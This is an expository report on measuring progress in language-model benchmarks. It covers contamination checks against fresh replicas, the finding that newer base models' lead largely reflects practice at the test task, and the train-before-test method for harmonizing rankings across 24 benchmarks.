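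Mathematics contests supply new questions without anyone having to commission them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on contests within hours or days of each event. To look for contamination in the older contests, it compared 2024 scores with 2025 scores on AIME and on HMMT, a harder student tournament.

One year's contest may be harder than the next, so the comparison uses human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. Suppose the contestant who beats 90% of the field scores 65% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. A model that scores 60% in 2025 should then have scored about 65% in 2024, and a higher 2024 score is a sign of inflation.

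Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this adjustment predicts. QwQ-Preview-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded the prediction by about 40 points. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, which Balunovic and colleagues attribute to developers being less likely to have trained on a less prominent competition. In the completion test described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B likewise restored six AIME problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

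The adjustment assumes that a contest that is harder for people is harder for models by the same amount. With 30 problems a year, an excess of 10 to 20 points is three to six problems, and a few problems that happen to be unusually hard for models would shift every model's result in the same direction. That could explain some of the smaller differences, but not why QwQ-Preview differs so much from the rest.

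New contests can also contain old material. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found problems similar to 8 of the 30 in AIME 2025 and to 1 of the 30 in HMMT 2025. Most of these contest problems were among the easier ones, so they had little effect on the results.

The reported margins of error may also be too narrow. Each model answered every problem four times, and the margins are calculated as if all the answers were independent. For GPT-5's average of 91.3% over 130 problems, this gives ±2.4 points. If a model tends to get the same problem right or wrong every time, the repeat attempts add little information about how it would do on other problems, and the true margin could be up to twice as wide.

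MathArena is hard to use for comparing a family from 2023 with one from 2025 because it leaves out models that don't reason at length before answering, and it stops testing a model once the same developer releases a strictly better one. Older models would also score too low for a drop to show, since those released before September 2024 scored under 10% on HMMT 2025. The best models scored above 90% on several contests in 2025, and Balunovic and colleagues expected these tests to stop separating them as early as 2026.

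### A private question bank over 30 months

An evaluator can follow models over a longer period by keeping a large stock of questions private and drawing a new sample for each test. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this with nearly 60 models from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, usually testing each within a week of its release. Its bank holds more than 220,000 questions in Chinese. About 78,000 come from university exams, and a language model generated the rest from these, for instance by turning multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones. Each run uses 1,000 questions from ten disciplines, and GPT-4o grades the answers from 0 to 3.

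The best open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 235B, scored 91.2 and 90.3 out of 100, compared with 93.7 for the best closed model and 82.5 for GPT-4o. Newer versions didn't always score higher. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below DeepSeek-V3.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues also ranked six models on the private bank and on C-Eval, a public test of Chinese exam questions. Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order between the two. Both open-weight models ranked higher on the private questions, where DeepSeek-V3 came second rather than fourth and Qwen 3 32B came fourth rather than fifth. Two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao 1.5 Pro, ranked two places higher on C-Eval.

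The team attributes these shifts to contamination. They report that the two models C-Eval ranked too high also completed the most questions in a test where models had to fill in missing parts of 1,000 questions. Their figures don't fully support this. DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 C-Eval questions, more than Doubao's 117, even though C-Eval ranked DeepSeek-V3 too low. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 224 questions from C-Eval, but also 179 from the private bank. Some of the private bank's exam questions may already have been online, or the missing parts may have been easy to guess.

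The private bank also differs from C-Eval in its mix of subjects, question types and difficulty, and a language model grades it. Any of these differences could change a model's rank. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.66, which isn't statistically significant with only six models, so the comparison can't establish either that the rankings agree or that they differ by more than chance. AISI's comparison of open and closed models on its own hacking tasks has a similar limit. Tests like these can rank models on questions they probably haven't seen, but without a matched public test they can't measure how much a public score is inflated.

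### Comparing models by training cutoff

Another approach gives the same test to models trained before and after it became public. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, announces such a check for Financial Touchstone, a set of 2,967 questions about 495 company reports, but the paper contains only other kinds of checks.

The most informative check for leaked answers compares accuracy when the model has the information it needs with accuracy when it doesn't. A search program picks five passages from a company's report, and the model answers from those. For 575 questions, the passages didn't contain everything needed. Accuracy across the 20 models was 77.9% when the passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they weren't. A model that had memorised the answers would have done much better without the right passages, so leaks can't account for most of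 the scores.

Spörer mentions training cutoffs only in a remark about the four models with the latest ones (Kimi K2.6, GLM-4.7, ERNIE 5.1 and Qwen3-Max). When the passages were insufficient, these models got 20% to 29% right, compared with 6.6% for Grok 4 and 12% to 13% for two Claude models. A leak would produce this pattern, but Spörer also used a newer grading model for these four, and they may be better at drawing answers from incomplete passages. Grading all the models with the same version would rule out the grading explanation. The newest edition of the test added 89 questions, which could act as a small replica, but a single model's score on them would have a standard error of about 4 points.

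### When a changed task is also a harder one

Writing new programming tasks takes much longer than writing arithmetic problems, so some evaluators modify existing ones. MaxxBench, released in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a test of coding agents. It might ask for lowercase filenames, for example. Its makers updated the reference solutions and the hidden tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun with two models:

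| Tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Modified | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Both models lost nearly the same share of their successes, 18% for DeepSeek and 19% for Kimi. Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may be overfitted to familiar tasks. Added difficulty could explain the drop equally well. If each modification adds one more thing to get right, and the models fail at it about one time in five or six, the scores would fall by this much without any contamination.

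To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator could check whether the modified tasks are harder for people or models that have seen neither version. Skilled programmers could attempt both versions, as people did for GSM1k, or the evaluator could run a model whose training data predates DeepSWE. The rerun included neither check. DeepSWE is a recent test, and *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) presents its 113 tasks as original work with no published solutions to retrieve. That makes a leak less likely, but developers could still practise on similar tasks.

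Comparing the two models' drops cancels the added difficulty to the extent that it affects both equally. Kimi's lead shrinks from 8.0 points to 5.5, which would mean its score was inflated by 2.5 points more than the other model's. With 89 tasks and a few attempts at each, the standard error is at least 6 points if the errors are independent. These results therefore give no good reason to think that one model's score is more inflated than the other's.

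### Replicas that are too hard, look different or leak

Subtracting one family's drop from the other's fully removes the effect of a replica's extra difficulty only if that difficulty lowers both families' scores by the same number of points. Often it doesn't, because a model that gets almost everything right has few questions near the limit of its ability. Suppose the replica is harder by the same amount for every model, reducing the odds of a correct answer by a third. A model that scores 90% on the public test then drops to about 86%, and one that scores 62% drops to 52%. The weaker model's score appears to be inflated by about 6 points more, although neither model was trained on any of the test questions.

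Comparing models with similar public scores avoids most of this problem. Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B both scored around 56% on GSM8K, but Phi-2 lost 6.3 points on GSM1k, while Llama 2 70B lost only 0.8. A harder test would have lowered both scores by about the same amount.

The two tests also have to use the same format. If the public test shows lettered options and the replica doesn't, a drop may only mean that a family is used to letters. Even a shared format can hide a drop if it doesn't suit the model, because the model may then fail questions whose answers it has memorised. With the standard GSM1k prompt, DeepSeek-Math 7B RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on the replica, which looks like no inflation. With the second prompt it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, one of the largest drops in the experiment.

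A replica also stops being fresh once developers can train on it. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, and the LLMEval-Fair team has since released its whole question bank. Contest problems usually appear online soon after the event. Publication lets others check the work, but it can skew comparisons between old and new families. A model downloaded in 2023 can't learn the new questions, while a family from 2026 may have trained on them. If it did, its replica score rises, the drop from its public score shrinks, and the public score looks more trustworthy than it is. An evaluator comparing an old family with the latest one therefore needs new questions each time and has to rerun the old models on them.

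## Practice at the test task: why newer base models looked better

A model that has practised the kind of task on a test keeps that advantage even when the questions are new. On GSM1k's new questions, Llama 3 8B still led Llama 2 7B by 33 points, which could come from its much larger pretraining compute or from more practice at word problems. To separate the two explanations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared old and new base models at equal compute, then gave all of them the same practice and compared them again.

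### Practising without the questions

In the paper, "training on the test task" means any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. Some developers do this openly. Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in their pretraining mix, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta did it less directly for Gemma and Llama 3, choosing the final data mixture based on how different mixtures affected benchmark results.

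None of these practices requires test items, so a developer can remove every leaked question from the training data and still have a model well prepared for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and want evaluators to equalize them across models instead of trying to ban them.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which Apple researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to the training examples of ten benchmarks and pretrained models on the top tenth. They had removed text that overlapped with the test sets. The models needed only 35% to 55% of the compute to match the accuracy of models trained on DCLM-baseline. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any benchmark example, so the selected data was mostly ordinary web text. When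 the researchers selected documents by their similarity to 39 other benchmarks, the resulting models still did at least as well on the original ten as the DCLM-baseline models. Practice for a particular test therefore can't be sharply separated from better training data in general.

### Old and new models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They took November 2023 as the dividing date because developers' technical reports began to mention these training practices around then. That put 34 models in the older group and 22 in the newer one, the latest being Qwen 2 from June 2024. They ran MMLU and GSM8K with the same settings as the Open LLM Leaderboard, and fitted this formula to the scores:

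> A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θ × N + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute. The accuracy from random guessing is r, which is 25% on MMLU. Models start to beat guessing once log C passes c_e, and above that threshold accuracy rises by α for each further unit of log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, and ε is random noise.

Suppose α is 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, and two models each used ten times the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing. The formula predicts 45% on MMLU for the older model and 45% plus θ for the newer one. So θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

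Newer base models led by an estimated 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant, with standard errors that account for similarities between models of the same family. Taken at face value, these results mean that developers had become much better at turning compute into capability within about a year.

### The same practice for every model

The next step was to fine-tune all 56 models on the same task data, with three passes through it. For MMLU, this was the benchmark's auxiliary training set, about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public datasets. Three passes through the mathematics data equal only about 0.03% of Llama 2's pretraining tokens, but fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with 400 hours for running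 the tests.

Afterwards the older models as a group were within half a point of the newer ones on both tests, and neither difference was significant. Some older models that had scored at chance level gained more than ten points, while most newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on the task.

Equal practice removes Δpractice from the sum at the start of this report. The remaining terms, including the differences in capability at equal compute and in exposure, must then add up to roughly zero. They could cancel out if the newer models had memorised more test items but were otherwise worse. A simpler explanation is that each term is small. The result is weaker evidence about exposure than about capability, because fine-tuning can erase memorised solutions, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with MATH.

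### Turning old models into new ones

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should reproduce it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each older model that had at least as much compute as the smallest newer one, using a single pass over practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. A slightly larger lead is expected, since every copy had practised and perhaps not every newer model had. When the copies and originals both received further fine-tuning, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

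This shows that equal fine-tuning removes an advantage known to come from practice. An evaluator also needs to know that it preserves real advantages, and the best evidence for that is the relationship between compute and scores. After fine-tuning, models with more compute still scored higher, and the formula fitted the MMLU scores even better, with R² rising from 0.94 to 0.99.

Another check used a classifier to distinguish older models from newer ones based only on their compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K, compared with 50% for guessing. After the older models were fine-tuned, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 52% on both benchmarks. With so few models, these percentages have a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so only the GSM8K result is strong evidence.

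### The same questions with and without letters

Giving every model the same fine-tuning shows that practice matters, but not what the newer models had practised. For multiple-choice tests, changing the format gives a good idea of what they had practised. On ARC and HellaSwag in the Open LLM Leaderboard's cloze format, the newer models had no significant lead at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both tests with lettered options, and also ran MMLU in cloze format. The table gives the gap between newer and older models, in points.

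| Test | Cloze format | Lettered options | Lettered options, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are significant. The questions, right answers and models are the same in both formats, yet the newer models have a large lead when the prompt contains lettered options. A model that had memorised an ARC question with its answer should favour that answer in cloze format too. The newer models' lead on these tests therefore seems to come mainly from being better at choosing between lettered options, rather than from remembered items or wider knowledge.

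Xu and colleagues searched training data and found no leaked HellaSwag questions, so leaks are also an unlikely source of an 11-point gap on that test. They found far more ARC-Challenge questions in DCLM-baseline than in the older Pile. But the newer group did not lead on ARC in cloze format, which suggests that models trained on later web data did not gain much from such leaks.

The argument is weaker for MMLU. Copies of MMLU usually include the answer letters, and in the *Hubble* experiments the effect of a leak depended on the prompt format. Models also score much lower on MMLU in cloze format, which makes a real difference in knowledge harder to detect.

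Studies of models during training also suggest that knowing a fact and picking its letter in a multiple-choice question are separate skills. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model could retrieve facts by completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, by answering multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and by answering multiple-choice questions with a negation only after 868,000. Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) note in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* that the small model SmolLM2 needed about 6 trillion tokens to beat guessing on lettered MMLU, while its cloze score levelled off much earlier.

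GSM8K isn't multiple choice, so the format experiment can't explain the 19-point gap on that test. The evidence against leaks there is that most models kept most of their score on the fresh replica.

### Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

To see how this affects comparisons between families, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues picked three that had probably been trained on very different amounts of test-like material. Pythia's training data, the Pile, probably contains little of it. Llama 2's web text may contain more, and Qwen 1.5's pretraining mix included instruction data.

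Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of the other two families wherever their compute overlapped. Every Pythia model scored at guessing level, so increasing Pythia's size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters appeared to make no difference. After equal fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Across the 56 models, the adjustment changed a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average and by up to 16.

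The token counts in the paper's model list show which of these models can be compared directly:

| Model | Pretraining compute (10²² operations) |
|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 2.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 16.8 |

Each of the other families has a model that used about as much compute as a Qwen 1.5 model. But the largest Pythia model used only about a quarter of the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, so those two families can't be compared directly at equal compute. The conclusion that they are equally good is an inference from the trend across model sizes.

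Pythia's jump from guessing level also shows that such a score is weak evidence of what an old model has learned. Without extra practice, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² training operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the compute of Pythia 410M. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of shift in OpenLLaMA models saved at intermediate points of their training. On both MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning let weaker models beat guessing, and more fine-tuning data let even weaker models do so. A family from 2022 that scores 25% on MMLU may have learned a good deal that the lettered prompt doesn't bring out.

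### Progress per unit of compute

The adjustment also makes the field seem to have moved more slowly. The Pareto frontier is a line showing the highest accuracy that any model has reached with a given amount of compute or less. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew it once for the older models and once for all 56, then measured the area between the two lines. Equal fine-tuning reduced that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

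Even the small areas that remain may overstate the progress. The frontier for all models includes the older ones, so it can never lie below the older frontier, and adding 22 more models would raise it somewhat by chance alone.

Comparing models at equal training compute is only one way to measure progress, however, and it leaves out running costs. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which is almost nine times its size, and it costs less to run.

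*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimates that capability at fixed compute rises by about 0.3 units a year. It models capability as a linear function of log compute, plus a term for the quality of a model's algorithms. That term rises whenever newer models score higher at equal compute, whatever the reason, so it would include the effect of practice. The estimate therefore doesn't contradict a gap near zero after equal fine-tuning.

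Progress may also depend on scale. Earlier work estimated that better algorithms increased efficiency by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 in small training runs (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They found that some algorithms save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. The regression uses the same θ at every level of compute, and the largest model in the newer group has only 20 billion parameters. The regression could therefore have missed an improvement that appears mainly in the largest runs.

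### Harder tests and other dividing lines

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran the same models, before and after the earlier fine-tuning, on five of the six harder tests that the Open LLM Leaderboard adopted in 2024. BBH consists of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH Level 5 is the hardest part of the MATH test. The table gives the gap in points.

| Test | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
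| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

All five gaps were significant at first. After equal practice, the newer models lost their lead on both GPQA and MuSR, which Hugging Face had chosen as tests unlikely to have leaked. But these base models scored only slightly above guessing on GPQA, so a real difference would be hard to see there.

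The gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 shrank but remained significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice data didn't match these tests well enough. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. On a four-option version of MMLU-Pro, the adjustment reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. They did no similar test for MATH Level 5, where the practice problems contained much less mathematical notation than the test. The remaining lead on MATH Level 5 could just as well be a real advantage in harder mathematics.

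Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference. The newer models led by 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and about 15 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning cut these leads to at most 1.4 points. Splitting the models by language instead of date gave a larger gap on MMLU. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led the mainly English ones by 9.2 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning reduced both gaps to about 1 point. The developers of bilingual models may have adopted test-task training earlier, which would fit the idea that newer models scored higher only because they had more practice at the test task.

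The pattern also held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Before equal fine-tuning, the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. Afterward, those leads shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think the early chat models did worse because their developers tuned them to please users and paid less attention to benchmarks.

### What the causal claim assumes

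The paper argues that newer models scored higher because they had practised the test task more. In its causal model, a model's training date affects its compute, practice and accuracy. Compute and practice also affect accuracy, and compute can affect practice because a larger corpus may contain more task-like text. Nobody can measure how much practice a released model has had, but an evaluator can intervene by fine-tuning every model on the same data and then check whether training date still affects accuracy.

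This adjustment works only if fine-tuning after pretraining has about the same effect as practice during pretraining, and if practice reaches a point where more of it adds nothing. Without such a point, the adjustment would be incomplete, because the newer models would still have had more total practice after the fine-tuning. The older models' success in catching up is some evidence that they received enough practice. The causal model also treats every effect except that of compute as linear.

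| Effect of being trained after November 2023 | MMLU (standard error) | GSM8K (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Through practice | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| By any other route | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The paper finds no evidence of any effect other than practice, but its GSM8K estimate is imprecise. The standard error is 3.2 points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. The newer models could have a real advantage of 6 points at equal compute, about a third of their original lead, and the study would probably not have detected it. On MMLU, the interval rules out an advantage of more than about 1.5 points.

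The number of models also makes the study look more precise than it is. The 22 newer models come from only ten developers, and eight of the models are Qwen models. Models from one developer share data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Standard errors can be adjusted for this grouping, but the adjusted errors are less reliable when there are few groups.

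Compute estimates are another source of error. The usual formula leaves out how often a developer repeated the data and any compute a larger model used to write synthetic text. Errors that vary from model to model mostly add noise, but an error shared by the newer models shifts the estimated gap between them and the older ones. If accuracy rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, understating the newer models' compute by half would make their lead look 6 points too large.

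Fine-tuning may also have held some newer models back. At the standard learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, accuracy fell for some of the newer models (Qwen 2, Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, OLMo 1.7 7B and Llama 3 8B), so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave these a lower rate. They then tried five rates on MMLU and gave each newer model its best one, while the older models kept their original settings. This changed the gap from half a point in the older models' favour to half a point in the newer models', so poor settings can't have lowered the newer models' MMLU scores by much. They report no such check for GSM8K, where the uncertainty is larger.

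A harder problem is deciding what counts as practice. Learning to answer with a letter is clearly different from knowing chemistry, but 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model both how to solve such problems and how to present an answer. If a developer put similar material into pretraining, the model may really be better at school mathematics, and anyone who uses it as downloaded will benefit. Equal fine-tuning compares what the models can do after the same extra training, which is useful to someone who plans to adapt a base model but less useful to someone who wants to run one unchanged.

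### Families from 2025 and 2026

The study's newest models predate the current practice of training models to reason at length before they answer. Later work covers more recent families but doesn't repeat the regression on training date. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* gives 61 models equal fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks, then checks whether different benchmarks rank the same models highest.

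Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various groups had tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the originally reported scores, the tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. When Wang and Heckel gave every model the same practice, a short round of reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, nearly the whole lead disappeared. The main exception was a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. It kept a consistent advantage, so some reasoning training adds something that practice alone doesn't.

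The scores before the adjustment mostly come from the papers that introduced each model, so differences in prompts and scoring code may account for part of the 27 points. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500, one of the tests, so reinforcement learning on those questions may have helped it recall solutions it had already seen. The comparison is of little use for judging families from different years, because a base model and its tuned versions share the same pretraining.

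A comparison of small models from 2025 comes closer to that. Podolskiy and colleagues tested their own model, Gamayun 1.5B, against Qwen 3 1.7B and several others. Qwen 3 led Gamayun by 13.8 points on MMLU and 7.2 on MMLU-Pro, both of which use lettered options. Gamayun led by 0.8 to 3.1 points on all five tests that are usually run without letters (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQa and the two parts of ARC). Podolskiy and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may favour tasks like those in MMLU.

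The pattern resembles the one from the format experiment, but it has other possible explanations. Gamayun's developers included about 380,000 generated multiple-choice questions in its tuning data, so it was also trained to answer with letters. Qwen 3 was trained on 14 times as much text and may have learned more of the material in MMLU. It also led by 12 points on GSM8K, which doesn't use answer letters. Fine-tuning both models on the same questions would help show how much of Qwen 3's MMLU lead comes from practice, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

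The result of such an experiment can depend on the practice data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. They also point out that MMLU's auxiliary training set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, while MMLU itself tests knowledge. This mismatch seems to matter little for lettered tests, since the same data closed the gap on HellaSwag. For mathematics, though, a 16-point difference is nearly as large as the gap that the adjustment is supposed to explain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable training data for many tasks is expensive or doesn't exist, and that an evaluator can't easily make up for practice on data that only one developer has.

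## Giving every model the same training before the test

Newer base models lost almost all of their lead at equal compute once every model had practised the task. The same remedy works for comparisons in general, not just between old and new models. Researchers call it train-before-test, and it has four steps:

1. Choose training data for the task, usually the training questions published with a benchmark.
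2. Fine-tune a separate copy of every model on that data, with the same number of passes and the same set of learning rates.
3. Score the resulting versions on validation questions, which appear in neither the training data nor the test, and keep each model's best version.
4. Run those versions on the test and rank them.

The third step is needed because no single learning rate suits every model. Picking the best version by its test score would reward lucky guesses, although it would be simpler.

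### 61 models on 24 benchmarks

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this procedure to 61 models from six families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. The 24 benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. To save memory, the team trained adapters instead of whole models. They trained each model for five passes through up to 50,000 examples per benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

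The team then checked whether different benchmarks put the models in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

> τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

For the models as released, tau between two benchmarks averaged 0.52. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks ranked 24% of the 1,830 model pairs in opposite orders on average. After equal fine-tuning, the average tau rose to 0.76 and the share of reversed pairs fell to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

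Some disagreement between benchmarks is reasonable, because a model can be good at medicine and bad at grammar. But GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematical word problems, and tau between them was only 0.55 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after it. Sampling error explains little of the change. When the team counted statistically indistinguishable models as tied, average tau still rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

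The team left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve on them with fine-tuning. The gain in agreement might be smaller on benchmarks like those, so the results may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

### Which families move

Rankings changed most on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions that requires the model to write its answers. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The table shows where some of the 61 models ranked on NQ-Open. The ranks are approximate because models whose scores don't differ significantly can appear in either order in the team's chart.

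| Model | Released | Rank as released | Rank after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 2019 | 36 | 49 |
| Pythia 12B | 2023 | 23 | 33 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 2024 | 50 | 14 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2024 | 40 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 5 | 13 |

On NQ-Open, the released version of Pythia 12B ranked 27 places above Qwen 1.5 14B, even though Qwen took about 16 times as much pretraining compute. After both models received the same fine-tuning, Pythia ranked 19 places below Qwen. Differences in how much the models had practiced the test tasks had hidden the newer models' lead on NQ-Open, but exaggerated it on MMLU and GSM8K.

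The likely reason is answer format. NQ-Open gives credit only for an answer that matches the key, so a model that knows the fact but replies with a full explanation can score zero. The effect of worked examples fits this reason. Five examples in the prompt show the expected format and teach almost no facts, yet they raised NQ-Open's average agreement with the other benchmarks from 0.23 to 0.44. Across all benchmarks, they raised average agreement from 0.52 to 0.61, over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning.

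### How much of the agreement comes from size

Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that a ranking is right. An evaluator who ignored the tests and sorted the models by parameter count would get the same order every time. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of the agreement could simply reflect size. Within groups of similar size, tau is much lower:

| Parameters (billions) | Tau as released | Tau after equal fine-tuning |
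|---|---|---|
| under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Fine-tuning helped in every group, but two benchmarks still ranked about 36% of the model pairs in the 7-to-8-billion-parameter group in opposite orders. Someone choosing between two families at that size can't rely on a single benchmark, even after equal training.

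Pythia provides a better check on whether the rankings are right. Its eight models trained on the same number of tokens from the same corpus and differ mainly in size, so the larger ones should do better on almost any task. As released, their rankings had an average tau of only 0.25 across benchmarks. Equal fine-tuning raised it to 0.88. For the four Yi base models and their tuned versions, which all had similar pretraining compute, tau rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

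The team also ranked the models by perplexity on ordinary text and compared that ranking with the benchmark rankings. They used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025, after every model in the study had been released. They left out Gemma because the software measured its perplexity incorrectly. Tau between the perplexity and benchmark rankings averaged 0.48 for the models as released and 0.74 after fine-tuning.

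For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning (tau = 0.78), so the ranking can't be just a product of the fine-tuning. The correlation was weaker for instruction-tuned models (tau = 0.51) because instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Finally, the team used principal component analysis to look for a single number per model that would account for its scores on all 24 benchmarks. The first component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, explained 70% of that variation before fine-tuning and 86% after. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%.

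The team interprets this component, which rises with pretraining compute, as a model's general potential. Compute varies by a factor of more than 5,000 among the models with published token counts, so a single dominant factor isn't surprising. Kearns found a similar effect of size in Open LLM Leaderboard data.

The component is still useful for comparing models trained with similar compute. After equal fine-tuning, Pythia 12B ranks two places above Qwen 1.5 1.8B, which was trained with slightly more compute. This supports the earlier finding that the two families are about equally good for the compute they used.

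### Practising on the test's own questions

The choice of fine-tuning data had changed a MATH-500 score by more than 16 points, so Wang and Heckel developed a method that needs only one question with a known answer.

The method uses reinforcement learning. The model writes 32 answers to a question, a program rewards the answers it treats as correct, and training makes those answers more likely. In the first stage, the model is trained on the single labelled question and learns what kind of answer the test requires. In the second stage, it is trained on the test's own questions without the answer key. In this stage, the program treats the model's most common answer as correct. If 14 of the 32 answers are "7" and no other answer is as common, the program rewards those 14, even if the right answer is 6.

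Using a different labelled question changed the MATH-500 score by less than 1 point. With this method, the correlation between GSM8K and MathQA scores rose from 0.58 to 0.91 across models from several families, which agrees with the result of ordinary fine-tuning on those two tests.

Both stages can be necessary. Wang and Heckel tried the second stage alone on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using a set of hospital cases with four possible diagnoses. The model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because unanimous answers always win the vote. With both stages, Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on the same cases rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%.

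However, the second stage isn't quite the same training for every model. Each model learns from its own votes, so a strong model practises on mostly correct answers while a weak one may reinforce its mistakes. This could disadvantage older families. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the two stages separately on ten models and found that each worked consistently on Qwen 2.5 but often failed on Llama and OLMo 2. Wang and Heckel's combination may be more reliable, but they didn't test it on families as old as Pythia or Llama 2.

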